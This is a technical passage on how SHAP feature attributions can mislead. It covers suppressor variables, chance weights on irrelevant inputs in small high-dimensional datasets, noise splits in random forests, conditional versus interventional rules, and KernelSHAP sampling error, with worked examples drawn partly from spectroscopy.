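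Suppose the inputs become known one at a time. The first peak reading moves the expected score only 0.10 towards the true class on average, because the disturbance hides most of the signal. Further peak readings add almost nothing, since all ten are nearly identical. When the baseline joins at least one peak reading, the expected score moves the remaining 0.90. The baseline gets this credit unless it comes first, so it gets it in 10 of 11 positions:

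$$\frac{10}{11}\times 0.90 \approx 0.82$$

The baseline therefore receives about four fifths of the expected credit, and each peak input receives 0.018. Mean absolute SHAP under the conditional rule gives a similar ranking, with 0.82 for the baseline and about 0.03 for each peak input. Much of this gap is again due to redundancy among the peak inputs. Grouping all ten into a single player gives them 0.55 and the baseline 0.45.

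Under the interventional rule, the baseline's expected credit is zero, because its SHAP values move the score towards the wrong class as often as towards the right one. Each peak input has an expected credit of 0.1. Anyone with labelled data can calculate this average, and for a linear model it is zero for every input uncorrelated with the label. The average doesn't show that the model needs the baseline.

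### The argument against attribution methods

The argument by Haufe, Wilming and their colleagues has four steps:

1. An input is important only if it is statistically associated with the label.
2. Suppressors have no such association.
3. SHAP and many other methods nevertheless give them importance.
4. These methods therefore cannot reliably do what people want from them.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, defend requiring that important features be associated with the label, because people who see an explanation assume at least that much. If a map marks a brain region as important for predicting a disease, researchers will usually discuss that region as a correlate or even a cause of the disease. The paper also describes a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A model can diagnose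 a disease better by subtracting the normal level for each sex, but a clinician who saw that sex was important might wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call this requirement the statistical association property. They argue that a method needs it if people are to use its maps to find faults in models or data, make scientific discoveries, or choose what to change in the real world. They also describe a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The attribution looks the same whether the model uses sex to predict job performance or to remove the effect of sex from another input.

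There is good evidence that SHAP credits suppressors. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the values for a model with two inputs. The first contains the label plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$. The second contains only noise, with standard deviation $s_2$, and the two noises have a correlation of $c$. The interventional SHAP values of the best linear score are

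$$\phi_1 = \alpha x_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \phi_2 = -\alpha\, c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\, x_2$$

where $\alpha$ scales the weights to unit length. The suppressor's value disappears only when the noises are uncorrelated, in which case the model has no use for it. Under the conditional rule, the suppressor gets half of this value plus a term that depends on the other input.

They also tried a Shapley method whose payoff is $R^2$, the share of the label's variance that a model explains. The suppressor's value is zero if the payoffs for all sets of inputs come from one full model, and negative under their formula if each payoff comes from a separate model. The negative value seems to result from scaling the weights to unit length. With ordinary least-squares weights, adding a suppressor raises $R^2$, so its value would be positive.

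In 2021, Wilming and colleagues extended the test in simulations with 100 sets of 1,000 images, each with 64 pixels. The class determined the brightness in the upper-left and lower-left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the class affected the upper-left and upper-right corners, so the upper right was useful mainly for removing the disturbance from the upper left. They trained logistic regressions and calculated SHAP values in a mode that allows for correlated inputs. Even when the classifiers were almost perfect, the average SHAP map assigned significant importance to the upper-right corner. SHAP was only moderately good at separating pixels associated with the class from the others. The article's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about whether SHAP assigned importance to the right half of a single image.

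In a harder version, the class affected only the upper-left corner, where the disturbance was also present, and the attribution methods did worse. These simulations confirm that suppressors get credit in larger models, but they cannot show that the credit is a mistake, because their scoring counts any importance given to the upper-right corner as an error by definition.

### Does importance require association?

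The model does need the suppressor. In the spectrum example, removing the baseline lowers accuracy by 37 percentage points, while removing any one peak input barely changes it. The table gives each input's predictive value as a share of the label's variance, using Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's definitions of the marginal value (the input alone), the conditional value (given all the other inputs) and the Shapley value.

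| Measure | Baseline | Each peak input |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal importance | 0 | 0.10 |
| Conditional importance | 0.90 | About 0 |
| Shapley importance | 0.82 | 0.018 |

A rule that classifies the baseline as unimportant because it is not associated with the label would badly mislead someone deciding which detector to remove.

Haufe and colleagues question what it means for a model to "use" such an input. In the example, the score is practically independent of the baseline, because a rising disturbance raises the peaks and the baseline together and leaves the score unchanged. This is a fair objection to calling the baseline a reason for the prediction. But if the baseline detector got stuck at zero while the peak detectors kept working, accuracy would fall to 63%. The hybrids that interventional SHAP creates would then be realistic, and the baseline's large SHAP value would be a useful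 warning.

Requiring every important input to be associated with the label also fails when only combinations of inputs carry information about the label. In the earlier example of two coin flips, neither flip would count as important, even though together they determine the label. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that in image classification the information may lie entirely in the relations between pixels. Martin and Haufe go further and call importance measures that consider one input at a time "insufficient".

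Haufe and colleagues also accept that people have different goals. They contrasted a surgeon, who must know where a brain function is located, with the designer of a brain-computer interface, who only needs to decode the patient's intention accurately. More recently, they noted that a developer may want to find all the inputs a model uses and remove the ones it doesn't use.

The requirement is therefore reasonable for someone who wants a list of possible markers, such as the surgeon or a chemist looking for a new compound, but it is too strict as a general definition of importance. The group shows that a SHAP map cannot serve as a list of markers without further evidence, but not that the map is wrong about the model. Wilming and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, keeping only the inputs that both the attribution method and a separate test of association select. This would remove the baseline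 and any input that is informative only in combination with others.

### Turning weights into patterns

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed converting the weights into what they call an activation pattern. The weights describe how to extract the signal from the inputs, while the pattern describes how strongly the extracted signal appears in each input. For a model with one score, the pattern is

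$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

This is the slope from a regression of input $j$ on the score. In the spectrum example, the pattern value is 1 for each peak input and 0 for the baseline. In the two-channel case, the pattern values are in the ratio 1 to 0, although the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2.

The pattern gives the suppressor a value of zero only if the model has fully removed the disturbance. Suppose the model subtracts 80% of the baseline, perhaps because a penalty on large weights has shrunk that weight. The score is then about $y + 0.2D$ and is still 95% accurate. But the baseline's pattern value rises to 64% of a peak input's, because the baseline is correlated with the remaining disturbance. If the model ignores the baseline entirely, its pattern value is 90% of a peak input's, although it has no weight and no association with the label. Haufe and colleagues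 acknowledge that a pattern is only as correct as the model it comes from.

A pattern also gives little information about which inputs the model depends on. If a model used only one peak input and the baseline, all ten peak inputs would still have a pattern value of 1. For an ordinary least-squares model, the pattern is proportional to each input's covariance with the label, which requires no model to calculate. The pattern helps locate a signal, but it cannot replace SHAP for working out what would happen if an input failed. Later methods, including PatternGAM and PatternLocal, extend the idea to non-linear models.

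### Giving the credit to the cleaned input

Martin and Haufe propose a causal version of the Shapley value that considers combinations of inputs but gives suppressors nothing. For each input $X_j$ and each set $S$ of the others, it uses the difference

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, \text{do}(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{do}(S)]$$

Here "do" again marks inputs that someone sets rather than observes. In the diabetes example, a glucose reading that someone sets no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so learning about breakfast reveals nothing about diabetes, and breakfast gets zero credit. If someone instead sets breakfast and observes glucose, the reading is easier to interpret, so glucose gets the credit for the correction.

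This matches most people's intuition about the example, but it has several drawbacks. The values no longer satisfy efficiency, and calculating them requires knowing which variables cause which. The method also assumes that no unrecorded variable affects two inputs, which would often be false for a spectrometer, where an unmeasured temperature change can shift many pixels at once. Martin and Haufe did not apply it to images, where the same pixel can show different things in different pictures.

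### Suppressors in the olive-oil spectra

Suppression is unlikely to be the main explanation for the olive-oil results. The forests trained on the first 50 pixels had no peaks to correct. The SHAP maps came from a separate forest for each window, so no forest could use a pixel in one window to correct a peak in another.

Michelucci and Venturini used raw intensities, so any offset common to all pixels would raise the peaks too. A forest trained on the whole spectrum could use dark pixels as a baseline to subtract from the peaks. But a decision tree can only approximate subtraction through a long series of splits, which would be difficult to learn from 19 or 20 oils. A linear model or a neural network could learn it much more easily.

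## Irrelevant inputs that the model fits by accident

A suppressor gets its weight by making a model more accurate. An irrelevant input can't do that, but it can still get a weight if its values happen to be higher in one class of a small training set. The model will then apply that weight to every new example, and SHAP will assign importance to the input.

### How large a chance difference can be

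Suppose a training set has 50 examples of each class, and each irrelevant input has a standard deviation of 1 and the same true mean in both classes. The gap between its class means in the training data then has a standard error of $\sqrt{1/50 + 1/50} = 0.2$. A real peak with a true gap of 0.5 lies 2.5 standard errors from zero. An irrelevant input will show a larger gap by chance, in either direction, about 1.2% of the time, so about 12 of 1,000 irrelevant inputs will appear to separate the classes better than the peak really does.

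The peak's gap also varies from one training set to another. If it is 0.3, about 134 irrelevant inputs will rank ahead of the peak. The average number of such inputs over many training sets is about 74.

The most extreme of $p$ independent normal errors typically lies about $\sqrt{2\ln p}$ standard errors from zero. With $n$ examples per class, the largest chance gap is therefore roughly

$$\sqrt{2\ln p}\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln p}{n}}$$

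This slightly overestimates the true size. The table gives the exact median of the largest chance gap, in standard deviations of the input.

| Irrelevant inputs | 10 examples per class | 50 per class | 500 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.21 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 1.52 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 1.78 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.22 | 0.99 | 0.31 |

Going from 1,000 inputs to a million raises the largest chance gap by less than 50%, while having ten times as many examples cuts it by more than two thirds. High dimension matters here mainly because high-dimensional data sets usually have few examples. With 12 extra virgin and 7 lampante olive oils, the most extreme of 400 independent irrelevant pixels would typically differ between the grades by about 1.5 standard deviations.

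Correlated noise in neighbouring pixels leaves fewer independent chances for a large gap. But it also gives neighbours similar errors, so chance gaps form bumps several pixels wide, which can look like peaks in an attribution map.

### How small errors accumulate

Chance weights that are individually small can ruin a model when there are many of them. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-Dimensional Classification Using Features Annealed Independence Rules*, analysed a simple classifier that weights each input by its estimated gap and adds up the results. For two classes with $n$ training examples each and $p$ independent inputs with a standard deviation of 1, their result gives an accuracy of approximately

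$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2\sqrt{D + 2p/n}}\right) \qquad\text{with}\qquad D = \sum_j \delta_j^2$$

Here $\delta_j$ is again the true gap in input $j$. Without the term $2p/n$, the formula would give the best possible accuracy. That term is the total squared error of the estimated gaps. Every input adds to it, but only informative inputs add to $D$. The earlier accuracies for the example with 900 faint inputs also come from this formula.

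Now take the peak from that example, whose gap is 2, and surround it with inputs that do not differ between the classes at all. With 50 training examples per class, the accuracy on new examples falls as follows:

| Irrelevant inputs added to the peak | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 54% |

The best possible accuracy is 84% in every row. Fan and Fan call this effect noise accumulation. They also simulated it with 4,500 inputs, about 90 of them informative, and 30 training examples per class. The classifier misclassified 25% of new examples when it used all the inputs, but only 1.3% when it used just the few with the largest apparent gaps.

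A few irrelevant inputs do little harm if the signal is strong. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) illustrates this with 100 examples and 1,000 inputs, of which only the first ten carry any signal. The classes were well separated with 40 inputs, but with 200 the accumulated noise outweighed the signal.

### Why held-out data do not remove the credit

Analysts often compute SHAP values on held-out examples to avoid rewarding overfitting. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) does this on the grounds that training data would inflate the attributions of inputs the model has memorised. For a linear model, however, using held-out examples makes almost no difference to mean absolute SHAP, because the accidental weight on an irrelevant input stays in the model and the input varies just as much in new examples as in old ones.

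The next table shows typical values for the peak with 1,000 irrelevant inputs and 50 training examples per class. Expected credit again counts movement towards the true class as positive.

| Measure | Peak | 1,000 irrelevant inputs together |
|---|---|---|
| Region total, training or new examples | 2.3 | 127 |
| Group value, training examples | 2.3 | 20 |
| Group value, new examples | 2.3 | 5.0 |
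| Expected credit, training examples | 2.0 | 20 |
| Expected credit, new examples | 2.0 | 0 |

No single irrelevant input has a mean absolute SHAP value close to the peak's, and their average is only 0.13. As a region, though, the irrelevant inputs outweigh the peak even by group value. Group values ranked regions by accuracy for the best linear score, but they don't here because the weights are wrong. The irrelevant region moves the score more than the peak does, in directions unrelated to the true class.

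Of these measures, only the expected credit on new examples exposes the problem. Like SAGE, it uses the labels.

### Accurate models that rely mostly on irrelevant inputs

Donoho and Jin (2008) showed in *Feature Selection by Higher Criticism Thresholding* that a model can fit irrelevant inputs by accident and still perform well on new examples. They studied data in which useful inputs are rare and individually weak, as they expected in measurements from gene chips and spectrometers. The classifier uses only the inputs whose apparent gaps between classes exceed a threshold.

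In their model, a fraction $p^{-\beta}$ of the $p$ inputs is useful, and each useful input has a true gap of $\sqrt{2r\ln p}$ standard errors. At $r = 1$, the useful inputs would be about as strong as the largest chance gap. Below that, an analyst can't reliably pick them out one by one. As $p$ grows, classification with the ideal threshold becomes perfect if $r$ is above a boundary, and is no better than guessing if $r$ is below it:

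$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases}\beta - \tfrac12, & \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34\\[2pt] \big(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\,\big)^2, & \tfrac34 < \beta < 1\end{cases}$$

For example, a million inputs with 100 useful ones correspond to $\beta = 2/3$. The boundary is then at $r = 1/6$, which is a true gap of about 2.1 standard errors, while the largest gap that arises by chance is about 5 standard errors. *Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features* (Moryoussef and Kipnis, 2026) extends the theory to more than two classes. The boundary stays the same for any fixed number of classes but becomes stricter if the number of classes grows with the logarithm of $p$.

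Just above the boundary, nearly all the inputs that the ideal threshold selects are useless. At $r = 1/3$ in the same example, half of them are. Both proportions are limits for very large $p$. The classifier can still work with this many useless inputs. If all selected inputs get weights of equal size, the separation between the classes is proportional to the number of useful inputs selected, divided by the square root of the total number selected. Selecting 100 useful inputs and 900 useless ones gives $100/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 3.2, the same as selecting 10 useful inputs and nothing else.

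Donoho and Jin did not discuss SHAP, but equal weights give each of those 1,000 inputs about the same mean absolute SHAP value. About 90% of the total therefore belongs to irrelevant inputs, even on new examples that the model classifies well. The highest-ranked inputs are no more likely to be useful than the rest, because useful and irrelevant inputs have similar SHAP values.

### Why random forests split on noise

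A decision tree grows by repeatedly splitting the training examples at a node into two groups. For each split, it tries every threshold on a set of inputs and keeps the one that best separates the classes. In a random forest, that set is a random subset of the inputs, commonly the square root of their total number. With 1,000 inputs, the subset contains 31, so if only one input is informative, the subset for a tree's first split has a 3% chance of including it. In the other 97% of trees, the first split has to use a noise input.

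Deeper in a tree, nodes contain few examples, so an irrelevant input can separate the classes well by chance. An irrelevant continuous input puts the examples in a random order. If a node holds three examples of each class, such an input separates them perfectly 10% of the time, and at least one of 31 such inputs does so 96% of the time. With ten examples of each class, this almost never happens. Requiring larger leaves therefore removes many accidental splits.

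Most random forest software also has a built-in importance score, mean decrease in impurity (MDI), which adds up how much each input's splits improve the separation of the training examples. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proves a bound on how much importance this score gives to noise inputs and shows that the expected bias is greater in deep trees than in shallow ones.

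Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, pointed out that TreeExplainer has a related problem when it explains the training data, as in the earlier calculation for a window of random numbers. When a noise split isolates a training example, the leaf outputs that example's label, and the noise input gets part of the credit. These contributions mostly have the same sign across the forest for a given training example, but for a new example their signs vary from tree to tree, so they partly cancel. Using held-out data therefore reduces the credit given to noise inputs more for a forest than for a linear model, but some credit remains because the noise splits are still in the trees.

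Loecher's example is a forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and an arbitrary passenger number. The passenger number received substantial SHAP values, and shuffling the numbers barely changed this. For one passenger, it had the second-largest influence on the prediction, well ahead of ticket class. Excluding each tree's training examples reduced the number's importance but did not eliminate it. Multiplying each SHAP value by the label before averaging, which amounts to computing expected credit, did eliminate it.

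### Splitting the sample

Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, tested the effect with 120 examples and five inputs. One input was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the null simulation, no input was related to the label, but SHAP gave more importance to the continuous input and to those with many categories, because they offer more places to split. In the power simulation, only the two-category input was informative. The probability of a positive label was 35% in one of its categories and 65% in the other. SHAP still inflated the importance of the other inputs enough to distort the ranking, though the built-in score was worse.

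This preference for inputs with many possible values probably matters less in a spectrum, where every pixel is continuous. The accidental splits in small nodes would still occur, most often in whichever region has the most pixels.

Loecher's correction divides the data into two halves and trains a forest on each. It then computes SHAP values for one half using both forests, so every input has two sets of values, one from the forest trained on those examples and one from the forest that was not. The two sets should agree for an informative input and be unrelated for an irrelevant one. In a version of the power simulation with a stronger signal and 240 examples, one set explained 91% of the variance in the other for the informative input, and at most 5% for each of the rest. The correction fits a regression line between the two sets and multiplies the original values by its slope, which shrinks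 the values for irrelevant inputs towards zero. A common scaling factor can then restore efficiency.

The shrunken values are no longer the SHAP values of any one model. Loecher acknowledges that the original values describe the forest correctly and are biased only when used to infer relationships in the data.

The correction also can't detect artefact inputs. A drifting dark signal, for instance, would be present in both halves of the data, so the two forests would give it similar SHAP values and the correction would keep them. With 19 or 20 oils, splitting the data would also leave each forest only about ten to train on.

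### Intervals for SHAP values

In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead keep the original trees and ask how far each SHAP value could move if a few extra training examples with unknown labels landed in the leaves. A leaf with five examples, all positive, outputs 1. Two more negative examples would lower this to 5/7, or 0.71. A leaf with 20 positives among 60 examples outputs 0.33, and two more examples would leave it between 0.32 and 0.35. Inputs whose SHAP values depend on small leaves therefore get wide intervals.

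The interval widths are a reasonable guide to instability. On four medical and scientific datasets, Zhu and colleagues also retrained their models on 100 random resamples. Inputs with wider intervals tended to have SHAP values that varied more between resamples, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests and 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees.

They then used the intervals to try to reduce accidental importance. Their pessimistic score replaces each SHAP value with the smallest magnitude in its interval before averaging. On Loecher's five-input design, it lowered the importance of the uninformative inputs. This is weak evidence that the remedy works, because the pessimistic score can never exceed the ordinary one and so tends to lower the importance of every input. A better test is whether it improves the ranking of the inputs.

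Both research groups tested this on simulated data with 50 inputs, five of them informative. The table shows how often a randomly chosen informative input ranked above a randomly chosen uninformative one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | Loecher | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| SHAP on examples each tree had not seen | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Sample-splitting correction | 0.89 | 0.79 |
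| Pessimistic score | not tested | 0.83 |

The pessimistic score barely improved on ordinary SHAP, and Zhu and colleagues averaged over only five repetitions, compared with Loecher's 100. They do not claim that the score completely removes the bias.

Leaf size may explain the disagreement over the sample-splitting correction. Loecher grew trees until the leaves could hold a single example, while the general protocol of Zhu and colleagues requires at least 5, 10 or 20 examples per leaf. The larger leaves probably explain much of the improvement in ordinary SHAP, and they would leave less for the correction to fix. Since the correction also halves the training data, it could then do more harm than good. Larger leaves are the simpler remedy if they don't reduce accuracy.

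### Adding noise to a neural network

*Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics* (Claborne, Flores and colleagues, 2026) tested how irrelevant inputs affect neural networks by adding them to real data. The data came from 60 samples of human lung cells, half of them infected with influenza. After cleaning, each sample had measurements of 120 small molecules (metabolites) and 2,146 proteins. The network processed the two kinds of data in separate branches and then combined them to predict infection.

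The researchers added between 100 and 4,000 random inputs to the metabolite branch, with means and variances like those of real metabolites. They used weighted Kendall's tau to compare the SHAP rankings of the original inputs before and after this addition. This measure is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones, and it gives more weight to agreement near the top. As a reference, they compared pairs of networks trained on the original data that differed only in their random seeds.

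Agreement fell steadily with added noise but generally remained high. How much it fell depended on the size of the network. In the "static" condition, the layers kept their original sizes, while in the "dynamic" condition, the metabolite branch grew with the number of noise inputs and the protein branch shrank.

| Initial layer size of the protein branch | More stable ranking | Other result |
|---|---|---|
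| 128 units | Dynamic | Accuracy fell in the dynamic networks but stayed almost perfect in the static ones |
| 512 units | Static | The static networks' rankings declined less than with 128 units |

There is therefore no simple rule for choosing layer sizes that protect the ranking. In the static networks with 128 units, test accuracy stayed nearly perfect even as the ranking changed. When Claborne and colleagues ranked both kinds of molecules together, the top metabolites fell in the ranking relative to proteins as noise was added to the metabolite branch.

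They suspect that a network with more noise inputs has more chances to find one that reduces its training error by accident. This is plausible with so few samples, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, because they tracked the ranks of the original inputs rather than how much credit the noise received. Noise inputs could also disturb the ranking just by changing how training proceeds.

Even without added noise, a molecule ranked near the top in one training run could fall to the middle in another. The top molecules also belonged to different biological processes from run to run, so the changes weren't just a matter of one molecule replacing a close equivalent. Random forests trained on only the top 10% of molecules did about as well as forests trained on all of them. Evidently, many different lists predict infection equally well, so one run's list is weak evidence that a particular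 molecule matters.

### What happens as examples are added

Accidental weights shrink as the training set grows, whereas weights that reflect real differences approach a fixed size. The table compares 900 irrelevant inputs with the 900 faint but informative inputs from the earlier example, each with a gap of 0.05. In both cases, the model weights each input by its estimated gap.

| Training examples per class | Region total, irrelevant inputs | Region total, faint inputs | Accuracy on new examples, faint inputs alone |
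|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 115 | 118 | 57% |
| 500 | 36 | 47 | 68% |
| 5,000 | 11 | 36 | 76% |

With 50 examples per class, the SHAP totals are nearly the same, so an analyst couldn't tell from them whether the region contains any information. With 5,000, the difference is obvious. Accuracy on new examples is more informative when data are scarce, because a model that uses only irrelevant inputs scores 50% on average, however well it fits its training set.

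Accidental fitting alone is a poor explanation for the olive-oil results, because it cannot systematically raise accuracy on unseen oils, and forests trained on the first 50 pixels probably did beat the baseline. It could still account for much of the SHAP map, since a forest can make some use of a real difference while also splitting on hundreds of differences that arose by chance.

Measuring more oils would help separate the two, but repeating the measurements on the same oils would not, because a chance difference between those oils would appear again. Measuring more oils would still not distinguish chemistry from detector drift if the group always measured the grades in the same order.

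## Credit for inputs the model does not use

An irrelevant input that a model has fitted by accident gets credit because it changes the score. If the model ignores an input, any credit comes from the attribution method. Conditional SHAP can credit an ignored input because it shares credit among correlated inputs, and estimating SHAP values from a limited sample can have the same effect. Exact interventional SHAP gives ignored inputs no credit, but it can give credit for behaviour that the model never shows on real data.

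### Correlated inputs and copies

Under the interventional rule, revealing an ignored input never changes the payoff, so its exact SHAP value is zero. The conditional rule offers no such guarantee. Suppose the score is simply $x_1$, and the model ignores a second input $x_2$. Both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Knowing $x_2$ alone changes the expected score from 0 to $0.9x_2$, but once $x_1$ is known, $x_2$ adds nothing. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so

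$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.9\,x_2) + \tfrac12(0) = 0.45\,x_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \phi_1 = x_1 - 0.45\,x_2$$

Mean absolute SHAP is then 0.36 for the ignored input and 0.50 for the one that determines the score.

When inputs are exact copies of each other, the first one added reveals the score and gets all the credit. If the data contain 99 copies of the input that the model uses, each of the 100 inputs is equally likely to be added first, so the 99 unused copies together get 99% of the credit.

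Many weak correlations can have a similar effect. Suppose a model uses only one peak pixel, and each of 900 background pixels has a correlation of just 0.1 with it, perhaps because the lamp's brightness affects them all slightly. If the background pixels are otherwise unrelated, together they can predict 90% of the peak's variance. Conditional SHAP gives them about 75% of the credit, measured as a share of the score's variance, and the peak 25%. Treating the background as one player lowers its share to 45%. Interventional SHAP gives the background no credit in either case.

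A conditional SHAP map can thus assign more importance to a noise region that the model never uses than to signal. This can't explain the olive-oil maps, because TreeExplainer in both of its modes assigns zero importance to any pixel that no tree splits on.

### Behaviour that real data never reveal

The interventional rule has the opposite fault. Suppose two pixels always have the same reading and the score is $6x_1 - 5x_2$. On real data, this score equals $x_1$. If the readings average zero, interventional SHAP gives the pixels $6x_1$ and $-5x_2$. These values correctly describe what would happen if someone changed one pixel alone, but in real data the two pixels always change together. A model with the score $x_1$ would make the same predictions on real data and have a very different map.

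Ordinary training can produce weights like these. When gradient descent fits a linear model to inputs that are always equal, it changes their weights by the same amount at every step, so any random differences between the starting weights remain. Suppose 1,000 such pixels start with random weights that have a standard deviation of 0.05, and training makes the weights add up to 1. The score then equals the shared reading, but the absolute weights add up to about 40, so the region total is about 40 times the group value. The effect is usually weaker in practice, because real neighbouring pixels are never exactly equal and a penalty on large weights would shrink the differences.

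Categories cause a similar problem. Programs often encode an occupation, for example, as a list of yes-or-no inputs with exactly one marked "yes". Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, point out that hiding these inputs one at a time can create a person with several occupations. They avoid this by treating the whole category as one input.

### The dispute over the two rules

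Janzing and colleagues explain why conditional SHAP can credit an input the model ignores despite the null-player property. That property guarantees zero credit only to an input that never changes the game's payoff, and in the conditional game the ignored input does change it.

The paper's argument for the interventional rule is that setting one input of a program does not change the others. This argument requires no knowledge of what causes what in the outside world. On this view, estimating the conditional payoff more accurately makes SHAP worse, and the paper warns researchers against trying to "improve" SHAP in this way.

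Janzing and colleagues note that Sundararajan and Najmi had already observed that conditional SHAP can give credit to unimportant inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi mainly studied a version that fills in unknown inputs from one fixed reference example. This version also gives zero credit to inputs the model ignores, but it still runs the model on hybrids that combine values from the reference example and the input being explained.

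Kumar and colleagues object to both rules. Under the conditional rule, the relative importance of two inputs can depend on whether the data include a redundant third. Suppose the score is A + B, where A and B are independent and vary equally, so each gets half the credit. If the data also include a copy of B that the model ignores, B and its copy split B's half. B now appears half as important as A, although the model has not changed. Under the interventional rule, the explanation depends on the model's output for combinations of inputs unlike those in its training data, where the output may be meaningless.

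Frye and colleagues argue for the conditional rule in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). They say interventional SHAP can hide a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive attribute and can produce unintelligible attribution maps for high-dimensional data. Suppose a lender's model ignores sex but uses height. Interventional SHAP gives all the credit to height, whereas conditional SHAP gives some to sex. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination would want to see that credit.

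*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third rule, which credits each input with its total effect on the prediction, including effects that pass through other inputs. Under this rule, an input the model doesn't use gets credit if it causes one the model does use, but not if the two only share a cause. Two pixels that respond to the same light don't cause each other, so the causal rule gives them the same values as the interventional rule.

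The interventional rule is better for finding out whether a model uses a noise region, but its result describes the function the model computes rather than how the model behaves on real spectra. Large SHAP values of opposite sign on nearly identical pixels suggest that the attribution map reflects unrealistic inputs that mix pixels from different spectra. Computing one value for each group of such pixels removes much of this effect because the pixels in a group change together.

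### Sampling error in KernelSHAP

An input the model ignores is guaranteed zero credit only when the Shapley values are exact. KernelSHAP estimates them by regression on randomly drawn sets of inputs. If the drawn sets that contain an ignored input happen to have higher payoffs than the rest, the regression gives that input some credit.

If the score is a sum of separate functions of each input, the regression can fit the payoffs perfectly, and this error disappears once there are enough sets. Interactions between inputs prevent a perfect fit. For the basic version of KernelSHAP, a rough calculation gives the standard deviation of the error for an ignored input as

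$$s \approx r\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln d}{m-d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of inputs, $m$ is the number of sets drawn, and $r$ is the typical size of the part of the payoff that the regression cannot fit. The table uses $r = 0.25$ and $m = 20{,}000$, and assumes the model ignores almost all inputs.

| Inputs | Standard deviation of the error, per ignored input | Region total of the ignored inputs |
|---|---|---|
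| 100 | 0.005 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 86 |

The error for each input grows slowly, but the region total grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs. If the strongest input has a mean absolute SHAP value of 2, no single ignored input comes close to it, but with 1,000 inputs the total for the ignored region exceeds 2.

KernelSHAP's estimation error for an ignored input averages zero over repeated runs, but mean absolute SHAP drops the signs, so the input gets an importance of about $0.8s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the error. Averaging the signed values from 25 runs on each example would cut this false importance to a fifth, but explaining more examples would not reduce it.

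Group values also help. KernelSHAP enforces efficiency, so the errors for all inputs add up to zero. The total signed error across the ignored region therefore can't be larger in size than the net error on the few inputs the model uses.

Some sampling methods avoid the problem. For example, a program can reveal the inputs one at a time in random orders and record how much each changes the score, keeping the same background example throughout each order. An ignored input then always adds exactly zero. If a region gets credit from KernelSHAP but none from this method, the credit is sampling error. Drawing each set of inputs together with its complement makes KernelSHAP more accurate by cancelling the errors due to interactions between pairs of inputs.

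Musco and Witter (2025) proved an error guarantee for a modified KernelSHAP in *Provably accurate Shapley value estimation via leverage score sampling*. Their method draws small, medium and large sets of inputs about equally often, and the number of model evaluations it needs grows roughly as $d\log d$. The guarantee limits the sum of the squared errors, which can be small while the sum of the absolute errors is large. In the row for 1,000 inputs, the squared errors add up to about 0.05, or 1% of the square of the strongest input's value, but the absolute errors add up to 5.4, so even an estimator with this guarantee can produce a misleading region total.

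### Disagreement between reruns

Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP explanations change when an analyst reruns the same method on the same model and example. They use "explanation multiplicity" to mean that one prediction has several substantially different explanations. In the main experiments, they ran KernelSHAP five times per example, each time with a new sample of 100 background examples, and compared every pair of runs. The table shows their results for FT-Transformer, a neural network.

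| Dataset | Inputs | Top-ranked input differs | Set of top three inputs differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 6% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 43% | 49% |
| German Credit | 16 | 4% | 28% |
| Arrhythmia | 278 | 36% | about 80% |

Give Me Some Credit has only ten inputs, so the program could evaluate all 1,024 possible sets of them. The instability on this dataset therefore came from the choice of background examples, not the number of inputs. Each run in effect calculated exact Shapley values for its own background examples, so an input the model ignored would have received zero in every run. Using 1,600 background examples instead of 100 reduced the disagreement about the top three inputs from 49% to 19%.

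On Arrhythmia, a heart-rhythm dataset, the program could evaluate only a tiny fraction of the possible sets. It also kept just ten inputs in each explanation, and two runs typically shared only about half of them. This disagreement is consistent with sampling error growing with the number of inputs, but Hwang and colleagues note that the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

The SHAP values generally changed little. Rankings can change a lot when several inputs have nearly equal SHAP values, and then it may not matter much which one comes first. The order matters more to a rejected loan applicant who is told only the top three reasons. For one applicant in German Credit, the model predicted bad credit with a probability of 94%, yet no input ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs.

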